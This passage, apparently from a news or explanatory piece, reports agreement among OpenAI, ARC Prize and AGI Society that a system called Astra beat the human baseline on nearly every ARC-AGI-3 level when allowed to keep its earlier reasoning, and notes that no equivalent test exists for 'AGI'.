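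OpenAI, ARC Prize and AGI Society agreed within a week on the narrowest claim, that Astra had beaten the human baseline on nearly every ARC-AGI-3 level when it could keep its earlier reasoning. The tasks were fixed, the human scores already existed and the testers had published their rules in March, but nobody had set up an equivalent test for "AGI".
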